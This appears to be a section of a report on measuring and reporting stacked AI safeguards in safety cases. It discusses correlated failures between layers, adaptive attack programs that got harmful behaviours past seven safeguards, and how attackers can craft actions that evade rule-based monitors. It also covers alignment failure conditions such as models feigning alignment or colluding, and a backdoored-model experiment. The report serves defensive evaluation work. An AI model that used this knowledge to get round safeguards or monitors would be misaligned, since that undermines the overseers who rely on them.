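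None of these papers tested safeguards. Kim and colleagues took questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched, which doesn't measure the joint miss rate. When two safeguards both allow a bad action, their answers always match, so the team instead needs to know how often both allow one. Still, the papers make it unwise to assume that a second vendor's model will catch what the first vendor's model misses.

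### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, two small open models from 2023:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers as harmful or safe
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
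- a method that makes several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote over the answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used an attack program to try to get 100 harmful behaviours past each safeguard. The program had information identifying the safeguard it faced and adapted its attacks accordingly. They repeated the whole search three times.

With no safeguard, the attack on Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time. Five of the seven safeguards left the success rate between 72% and 75%. The voting method lowered it to 65%, and the guard model to 3%.

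The first step in testing whether safeguards share weaknesses was to measure how similar the results of two attacks are with no safeguard. The correlation was 0.62. If each attack succeeds on 74 of 100 behaviours, this means that both succeed on about 67, compared with 55 if the results were independent. Some behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others, and both attacks succeed more often on those.

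The overlap between two safeguards' failures can be attributed to the safeguards only if their correlation exceeds 0.62. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so the experiment couldn't show that any pair's true correlation exceeded the threshold. This doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, which would require correlations near zero.

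Most of the correlation between safeguard failures arose because some behaviours were easier to elicit than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared behaviours that were equally easy to elicit from the unprotected model, the average correlation across the 15 pairs of safeguards fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards shared only the difficulty of the behaviours predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On Llama 2, comparing equally easy behaviours reduced the correlation by only 34%.

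These shares would be more informative if the safeguards had worked. In a further test, all the safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, so they had a correlation of 1 with each other and with having no safeguard. An analyst who saw only their correlation with each other might conclude that they share a blind spot, when neither had blocked any attacks.

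A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection. With Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the results were almost the same as with no safeguard.

Dependence between strong safeguards is hard to measure because few attacks get through. The guard model let through so few that its correlations with the other safeguards, between 0.01 and 0.11, are weak evidence about what it shares with them. Llama 2 posed a similar problem because it resisted attack better than Vicuna. Without a safeguard, attacks succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours, and the three estimates of the no-safeguard correlation were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the only estimate was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third run added the two lower estimates, and the result was no longer clear. Companies most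 want to combine effective safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring the dependence between them as an open problem.

An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. A human checked 618 of its harder cases and judged more of them successful than the grader had. Using the human's labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points for some safeguards, but no pair of safeguards had a correlation above the no-safeguard correlation.

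### Predicted and measured stacks

For the six safeguards other than the guard model, multiplying the separate miss rates on Vicuna predicts that 14% of attacks succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed got a better estimate, 47%, by counting the behaviours that got past all six in separate tests. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced attack success by about 7 percentage points.

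They also attacked four pairs of safeguards. For each pair, the attack success rate predicted from separate tests was 7 to 9 percentage points too low, and the pair let through at least as many attacks as its better member did alone. On Llama 2, the predicted success rate against the six safeguards combined was 1.3%, but the actual rate was 6.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between safeguards. But much of the gap in the pairs could be luck, as with the earlier layers that never blocked anything. With no safeguard, luck alone produces a gap of about 7 points (74% against 67%). One of the four pairs combined the two text filters, which stopped almost none of the adaptive attacks, so they had little opportunity to interact.

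The evidence that safeguards interact is much better on harmless prompts, because testing them involves no search and so luck in the search can't affect the results. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

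In the study's best safety result, no attack got past all seven safeguards on Llama 2 in 300 attempts. But the same stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts, and a single safeguard that refused everything would block attacks just as well.

### What an attacker changes

A second attack program, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many tries, succeeded less often than the first against every safeguard except the strongest, the guard model. The guard model had looked essential against the first program, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%, but it cut the second program's rate only from 22% to 19%.

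The ranking of the safeguards also changed. The instruction that encourages refusal did nothing against the first attack program, which succeeded 75% of the time, but was the best defence against the second, which succeeded 7% of the time. A company that tested only with the first program would probably have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction. Even if the safeguards were independent, a combined estimate that used 3% for the guard model would have been about six times too low against the second program.

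Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a general reason why measurements of this kind don't carry over from one attacker to another. They consider two intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for break-ins. If P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that detectors A and B miss it, then

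joint miss rate = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x).

This is the difficulty model with each attack weighted by how often it occurs. The difference in security is that the attackers control P(x).

Suppose a test set contains three types of attack, and the detectors fail independently within each type. The numbers are invented.

| Type of attack | Share of test set | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
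| 1 | 60% | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 39% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Over the whole test set, detector A misses 13.7% of attacks and detector B misses 19.6%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.7% of attacks. Both actually miss only 1.2%, so the correlation between their misses (φ) is about −0.1. A different mix of attacks can raise the joint miss rate even if the detectors stay the same. If half of the attacks are type 1 and half are type 3, φ rises to 0.4 and 32% of attacks get past both detectors. If attackers send only type 3, 64% get past both.

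Attackers can find type 3 without seeing the table, by trying different things and repeating whatever works. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The 1% share in the test set would then be almost no guide to the attacks the detectors face.

They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, which also tightens the guarantee that holds however the detectors' failures are related. Using the better detector's overall miss rate gives an upper bound of 13.7% on the share of attacks that both miss. Using the better detector's miss rate within each type lowers the bound to 0.60 × 2% + 0.39 × 2% + 0.01 × 80% = 2.8%. Both bounds apply only to the test set's mix of attacks. If attackers can choose the type, the bound is 80%.

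Separate results for each attack type also help a designer choose the next layer. Littlewood and Strigini call it *tailored diversity* when each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. In the example, a third detector that catches half of type 3 attacks and nothing else would help far more against a determined attacker than one that catches 90% of types 1 and 2.

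An extra layer can still add a lot of work for an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find internet addresses. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker 13 times as much work as guessing one, but exploiting a defect in software that all 13 share takes hardly any more work than attacking a single server.

The rules in Yang's experiment could lose their value in this way. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. If every bad action evaded the rules and was no easier for Opus to spot, the share getting past both layers would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, the share that Opus misses on its own. The near-zero correlation on the fixed test set would not reveal this risk. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one text filter blocked every prompt from an older, fixed attack but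 none of 100 prompts from the adaptive one.

### Alignment techniques and shared conditions

Nobody has comparable measurements for methods that try to make the model itself safe, and Dung and Mai rely on judgement instead. They take seven alignment techniques and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The techniques are:

- *human feedback*: people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the better ones
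- *AI feedback*: another model gives the ratings, following written principles
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- *debate*: two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner
- *representation engineering*: researchers find and change the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
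- *iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into parts for AI systems to solve, and developers train a stronger system on the results

Their table of results can be rearranged by condition:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
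| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
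| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also the cheap techniques that fit easily into how companies already train models, so companies are most likely to stack the layers that Dung and Mai expect to fail together. One experiment they cite supports this concern. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave when its prompt contained a hidden trigger, and a combination of standard safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour.

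The exceptions suggest better combinations. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI and representation engineering share none, although Scientist AI has two unclear entries and might not be compatible with current training methods. The cost condition differs from the rest because it removes a layer from the stack altogether. If developers won't pay for Scientist AI, the other techniques have to work without it.

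Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. Their table does not mark iterated amplification as prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The table gives neither the probability of the condition nor the chance that two techniques both fail once it occurs, so it can't be used to derive φ or a joint miss rate. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 is still a theoretical analysis. It is more useful as a list of common causes to test for.

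### The missing experiment

Neither of the two measurement studies ran an adaptive attack against text-matching rules and a judge together, the combination that looked best in Yang's data. An experiment could compare that stack with a stack of two judges, using the same bad actions, attack programs and number of tries. The researchers would also need to attack each layer alone and the agent with no safeguard. If the rules and the judge together let through about as much as the judge alone, their near-independence doesn't hold under attack. If they let through much less than both the judge alone and the two judges together, mixing kinds of safeguard helps against attackers as well as in ordinary use.

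The results so far suggest that the researchers should repeat each attack at least three times, since a third run overturned the apparent result on Llama 2. They should also use more than one attack program, because the strongest safeguard differed between programs. The tests should include harmless actions, because otherwise a stack that blocks everything would score best.

The number of attempts needed to detect correlated misses depends on how strong the layers are. If two layers each miss 1% of attempts and their misses are independent, the chance that both layers miss the same attempt at least twice in 3,000 attempts is about 4%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.1, the chance is about 84%. So 3,000 independent attempts would usually be enough to detect a correlation that makes the joint miss rate eleven times the product of the individual rates. In an attack program,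 those attempts need to come from many separate searches, because prompts from the same search are not independent.

To test whether the safeguards share a weakness or only face the same hard cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest keeping the safeguards fixed and changing the model they protect. If the overlap in failures comes from the model, making its safety training more robust should lower the correlation between the safeguards.

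Other kinds of layer also need testing. Yang names human reviewers, judges that aren't general chat models, and fixed controls other than text matching. Limits on an agent's permissions would be a good place to start, because an attacker can't get around them just by rewording an action.

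## How to report stacked mitigations in a safety case

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers who stack safeguards can at least show in their safety cases which parts of a combined figure come from measurement and which from assumption. The table lists what readers need to tell these apart, and where each item comes from. The EU code in the last row is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

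| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| The baseline and the pathway it covers | Arithmetic |
| Each layer's miss rate and the inputs behind it | Yang, whose rules did far better on some sets of actions than on others |
| Whether later layers' rates are conditional | Arithmetic (the chain rule) |
| The dependence assumption and its evidence | Separate miss rates can't be combined without an assumption; which one to make is disputed |
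| The whole-stack result with its confidence limit | The limit is arithmetic; how far the result applies to attackers is disputed |
| The range from the plain product to the strongest layer alone | The upper end is arithmetic; the lower end is disputed |
| False alarms | Yang, who counts them separately from misses |
| What would void the figure | Measure 7.2 of the EU code |

The percentage reduction depends on the baseline. In the earlier example of novices misusing an AI assistant, safeguards cut the expected successes by 80%, from 0.40 to 0.08 a year. But 0.05 a year would happen with no assistant at all, so the safeguards cut the successes that the assistant adds by 91%, from 0.35 to 0.03. Both percentages are correct, and a developer who gives only one of them should say which baseline it used.

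The figure also covers only one pathway. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues make a separate claim that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along that pathway. Testing the stack provides no evidence for this claim.

The lower end of the range is disputed because layers that catch one another's misses can reduce risk by more than the plain product implies. The product is still worth reporting, since many readers will calculate it themselves and should see how it compares with the other figures.

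Independence is hard to demonstrate, because a team that finds no significant correlation may simply have too few shared misses to detect one. Yang therefore tested the stronger claim that the rules and a judge are close to independent. The test used an odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one they caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang would have accepted anything between 0.5 and 2. Three of the four pairs had so little data that they would have failed the test even with an odds ratio of exactly 1.

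All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. Two of the AI judges also passed it, even though their odds ratio of 8.5 showed clear dependence, so Yang discarded the test. Yang reports instead that no coupling was detected and that independence was not established, which is a good model for a safety case with similar data. The interval for the odds ratio should go next to that statement. For one pair of rules and judge, it ran from 0.31 to 10.

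### A specimen

Suppose the running example is a chat assistant that could help someone write malware. Layer 1 is a classifier that blocks harmful prompts, layer 2 is the model's training to refuse, and layer 3 is a classifier that blocks harmful answers. Their separate miss rates are the usual 10%, 20% and 30%, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | With all three layers off, all 1,000 attempts produced working malware |
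| Pathway | Requests through the paid service; not stolen copies of the model, or work split between several accounts |
| Test inputs | One attempt from each of 1,000 separate attack searches against an older version; nobody adapted them to this stack |
| Layers alone | Layer 1 missed 100, layer 2 missed 200, layer 3 missed 300 |
| Conditional results | Layer 2 missed 50 of the 100 that passed layer 1; layer 3 missed 30 of those 50 |
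| Whole stack | 30 of 1,000 got through; at most 41 with 95% confidence |
| Dependence | No assumption needed for the 30; independence would have given 6 |
| Range from separate tests | 6 (plain product) to 100 (layer 1 alone) |
| False alarms | The layers alone refused 10, 20 and 30 of 1,000 harmless requests; the stack refused 45 |
| Counting rule | A referral to a human counts as a miss |
| Void if | The model, a classifier or its instructions change, a new group of users gets access, or someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests |

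A reader can check the rows against one another with the chain rule: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03, which matches the 30 attempts that got through. Layers 2 and 3 did much worse on the attempts that reached them than on the full 1,000, so the plain product is too low by a factor of five.

The confidence limit can change the decision. A developer who can tolerate 35 successful attempts in 1,000 might be satisfied with a measured 30, but the true rate could be as high as 41. If 3% of attempts kept getting through, the developer would need to test nearly 4,000 attempts to bring the limit down to 35 in 1,000.

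A developer who had tested the layers only separately would have to write "not measured" in the conditional and whole-stack rows. It could then report only the range of 6 to 100 and any argument for believing one end more than the other. This is much less useful than the figure of 30, but readers can see from it which test to ask for.

### The methods side by side

The next table collects the results of the different methods for the running example, rounded to whole attempts.

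| Method | What it takes for granted | Attempts that get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | The layers fail independently | 6 |
| Human-error equations, low dependence | The label "low", with the strongest layer first | 8 |
| Human-error equations, moderate dependence | The label "moderate", with the strongest layer first | 13 |
| Shared cause added to the product | One cause behind a tenth of layer 1's misses | 15 |
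| Geometric mean | The truth lies midway between the product and 100 on a logarithmic scale | 24 |
| Whole-stack test in the specimen | Real attempts resemble the test | 30 |
| Human-error equations, high dependence | The label "high", with the strongest layer first | 39 |
| Bound with tested credit for layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 stops at least 40% of what reaches it, and layer 3 at least 25% | 45 |
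| Midpoint of the product and the strongest layer | The truth lies midway on an ordinary scale | 53 |
| Bound with tested credit for layer 2 | Layer 2 stops at least 40% of what reaches it | 60 |
| Strongest layer alone | Nothing about dependence | 100 |

The table leaves out the road-safety exponent and the sum of the reductions, which give impossible results for these layers. It also has no row for developers who argue from the layers without giving a combined figure.

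Every figure between 6 and 100, except the 30, depends on a parameter or a partial credit. The specimen supports both partial credits. Layer 2 stopped 50 of the 100 attempts that reached it and layer 3 stopped 20 of 50, so crediting layer 2 with stopping 40% and layer 3 with stopping 25% is cautious enough to allow for chance in each test.

"Our three independent safeguards block 99.4% of attacks" would be a misleading report of these results. The multiplication is right, but the sentence presents a calculated figure as an observed one. Readers can't tell whether "independent" means that the layers rarely fail together or only that different teams built them. "Attacks" also suggests attackers who adapt to the safeguards, but the tests didn't include any.

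A sound report would read: "Together, the three layers let through 30 of 1,000 attempts that nobody had adapted to them, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 41. Based on their separate test results, they could have let through up to 100, or about 6 if they failed independently." This is longer and less flattering, but it gives critics something specific to challenge, such as the choice of attempts.

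### Dividing the credit

Safety cases often describe how much each layer contributes, but as with the child health measures, that depends on the order in which the layers get credit. If the three layers are independent, layer 1 stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, wherever it comes in the order. That is 900 attempts when it comes first, but 54 when it comes last, because only 60 reach it.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. With three layers there are six orders. Layer 1 comes first in two and stops 900 each time. It comes second after layer 2 in one, where it stops 180, and second after layer 3 in another, where it stops 270. In the remaining two it comes last and stops 54. Its average is

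(900 + 900 + 180 + 270 + 54 + 54) / 6 = 393.

This average is called the *Shapley value*, and it comes from the mathematics of dividing a gain among people who cooperate.

| Layer | Stopped if first | Stopped if last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 54 | 393 |
| 2 | 800 | 24 | 328 |
| 3 | 700 | 14 | 273 |
| Total | 2,400 | 92 | 994 |

Only the last column adds up to the 994 attempts the stack stops. The first column counts many attempts two or three times, and the middle column omits every attempt that more than one layer could have stopped.

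Averaged shares are useful for summarizing past performance, for example when several teams want to know what each contributed, but they are a poor guide to which layers to buy or remove. Suppose a company adds an exact copy of layer 1 that misses the same 100 attempts. Together the two copies stop 900 attempts, as layer 1 did alone. Each copy gets an averaged share of 450, even though the company could remove either one and still stop the same 900.

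A reader deciding whether to add or remove a layer needs the absolute change in how many attempts get through. In the specimen, removing layer 3 would raise that number from 30 to 50 in 1,000. The reader can weigh those 20 additional attempts against the cost of the layer.

The relative reduction is the share of attempts reaching a layer that the layer stops. It is useful for applying a result to a different number of attempts, if the mix of attempts stays the same, but it can mislead readers who compare layers. If the layers were independent, layer 3 would stop 70% of the 20 attempts that reached it, or 14. In the specimen it stops only 40%, but 50 attempts reach it, so it stops 20. The overlap makes layer 3 look worse in relative terms even though the company would lose more by removing it.

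A developer who reports relative reductions should also report how many attempts reached each layer. Readers can then work out the absolute change and see whether a large percentage is based on only a few attempts.

### False alarms

An attack has to get past every layer, so adding a layer that can only block never lets more harm through. A report that counted only misses would therefore always favour another layer. But a system with more layers can also refuse more harmless requests, because any one layer can block a request.

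In the specimen, the layers alone refuse 1%, 2% and 3% of harmless requests. If their false alarms are independent, the stack refuses

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97) = 5.9%.

However much the layers' mistakes overlap, the stack refuses at least 3% of harmless requests, the rate of the worst layer, and at most 6%, the sum of the layers' rates. Layers that make the same mistakes let more attacks through than independent ones, but they refuse fewer harmless requests.

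Even if a stack refuses only a small share of harmless requests, the number refused can be large. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. At the specimen's rate of 4.5%, the stack refuses about 45,000 harmless requests and stops 97 harmful ones, or about 460 harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped. Layer 3 accounts for between 15,000 and 25,000 of those refusals and stops two harmful requests that the other layers missed. That could be a good trade if the harm is as severe as a bioweapon, but a bad one if the harm is minor.

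Yang's results show why a safety case should report both misses and false alarms. Judged on misses alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks far better than the newer Sonnet 5, with 21 misses to Sonnet 5's 95. But on 379 harmless actions, Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms (20%), while Sonnet 5 raised 4. Haiku raised 18 and Opus 16, so stacking those two with Sonnet 5 would produce between 18 and 38 false alarms, depending on how much they overlap. Replacing Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 in that stack would increase the total to at least 76.

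GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also asks developers to report both kinds of error, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside performance in each category of biological risk. Developers should measure false positives on the full stack because layers can interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own.

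### When the figure expires

A layer's miss rate can change even if nobody modifies the layer. Suppose the developer in the specimen retrains the prompt classifier and its misses fall from 100 to 50, but the 50 attempts it now catches are the easy ones, which the model would have refused anyway. The remaining 50 are the ones the model already failed to refuse, so the model's conditional miss rate rises from 50% to 100%, and the stack still lets 30 attempts through.

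A developer who combined the new classifier's 5% with the old conditional rates would get 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 15 attempts in 1,000. The retrained layer is twice as good on its own, but the correct combined figure is 30 in 1,000. Any change to a layer therefore invalidates the conditional rates of all the layers after it.

A safety case should record each AI judge's version, its instructions and how many cases it reads at once, because the version number alone may not capture everything that matters. The operator's notes for an earlier round of Yang's experiment also list Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. In that round the judge missed 38 bad actions and raised 6 false alarms, compared with 21 and 76 in the later round. Nobody logged the version in the earlier round, so it may have been a different model. The instructions also differed, because Yang removed a list of example threats from them before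 the later round.

New users change the mix of requests. Opening a service to biologists might add many harmless requests that look alarming, while making it free might attract people who would never have paid to try an attack. The same model may also run with different safeguards for different customers. The GovAI report recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model, instead of once per model. A developer with a filtered public service and an unfiltered one for trusted laboratories would need two assessments.

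Test conditions can also come to differ from real ones. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes claims that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If the developer weakens a classifier after release because customers complain, the first claim becomes false and the old figure no longer applies.

### What official guidance asks for

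The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. A rule that users may not launch cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, others keep dangerous people out, and the rest keep the first two working over time.
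3. Gather evidence that they are effective, with third parties either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

These steps are recommended but not required. In the third step, red teams may test "either all safeguards combined or individual components". In the fifth, developers combine all the evidence into a justification, but the institute's summary gives no rule for combining results from separate components. A developer could follow it by multiplying the layers' results together or by counting only the strongest layer. The guidance may become more specific. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute set out which technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them.

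The EU code has more exact duties. Developers can choose whether to sign it, and those who don't can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The most relevant duties for signatories are:

| Measure | Duty |
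|---|---|
| 3.4 | "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." |
| 4.1 | Include a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| 5.1 | Use mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
| 7.2 | Report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold |
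| 7.3 | Compare the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited" |
| 7.6 | Update the report when something has "materially undermined" the justification |

"Fully elicited" means roughly that testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can. Measure 7.3 therefore comes close to requiring a baseline and a residual risk for the whole stack. It also requires a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations. For a company's most capable models, Measure 7.6 requires a new report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the change.

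None of the code's Measures 1.1 to 9.4 explains how to combine several mitigations or calls for a false-alarm rate. Risk estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a developer could meet Measure 3.4 with any method in the methods table or with the word "moderate". But Measure 3.4 also requires risk estimation methods that are at least state of the art. A regulator could reasonably argue that multiplying the miss rates of two AI judges no longer qualifies, because measurements now show how often such judges miss the same actions.

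The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is a good place to account for possible dependence between layers. A developer that has only tested the three layers separately could report the product of their pass rates, equivalent to 6 attempts getting through, as its estimate. It could then add a margin of 94 and base its decision on 100. If it later tested the layers together and 30 attempts got through, it could reduce the margin and show the regulator why.

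The GovAI report comes closest to a combined result. It notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches how results for the different parts could be combined into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A level is easier to act on than a list of miss rates, but two stacks with equally good parts could get the same level and let through very different numbers of attempts, unless the level also depends on a test of the parts together.

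### Confidence in the argument

The 95% limit in the specimen accounts only for chance variation in the test, not for the possibility that the attempts were unrepresentative or that the graders missed successes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases in other industries normally assess how much confidence the argument deserves. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model is safe to release, warns that a false claim could invalidate its conclusion.

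A safety case also requires combining confidence in separate claims. Clymer and colleagues' outline has eleven claims at its lowest level, including that the test requests are representative and that the red teamers are more competent than real novices. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each claim and the conclusion needs all eleven. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 57% confident that all the claims hold (0.95¹¹). That figure rises to 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, and falls to 45% if no two of them could be false together.

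Confidence in the argument is higher when the doubts are dependent, even though dependence between misses makes a stack weaker. The cautious approach is therefore to add the doubts, which total 55% and leave 45% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 55% chance of disaster, since a false claim might change the risk only slightly. A developer should keep this confidence separate from the miss rate. More attempts would tighten the 95% limit, but they wouldn't correct for unrepresentative requests.

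Some safety engineers would object to any fixed list of items. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to turn safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case should fit its system and change with it. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

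The items proposed here specify what developers disclose but don't set a limit on acceptable risk, so they aren't the kind of standard that Feakins and colleagues reject. A company could still fill in every row using 1,000 easy attempts. Publishing the attempts, or giving them to an outside evaluator when they are too dangerous to publish, would let someone else see that they were easy.
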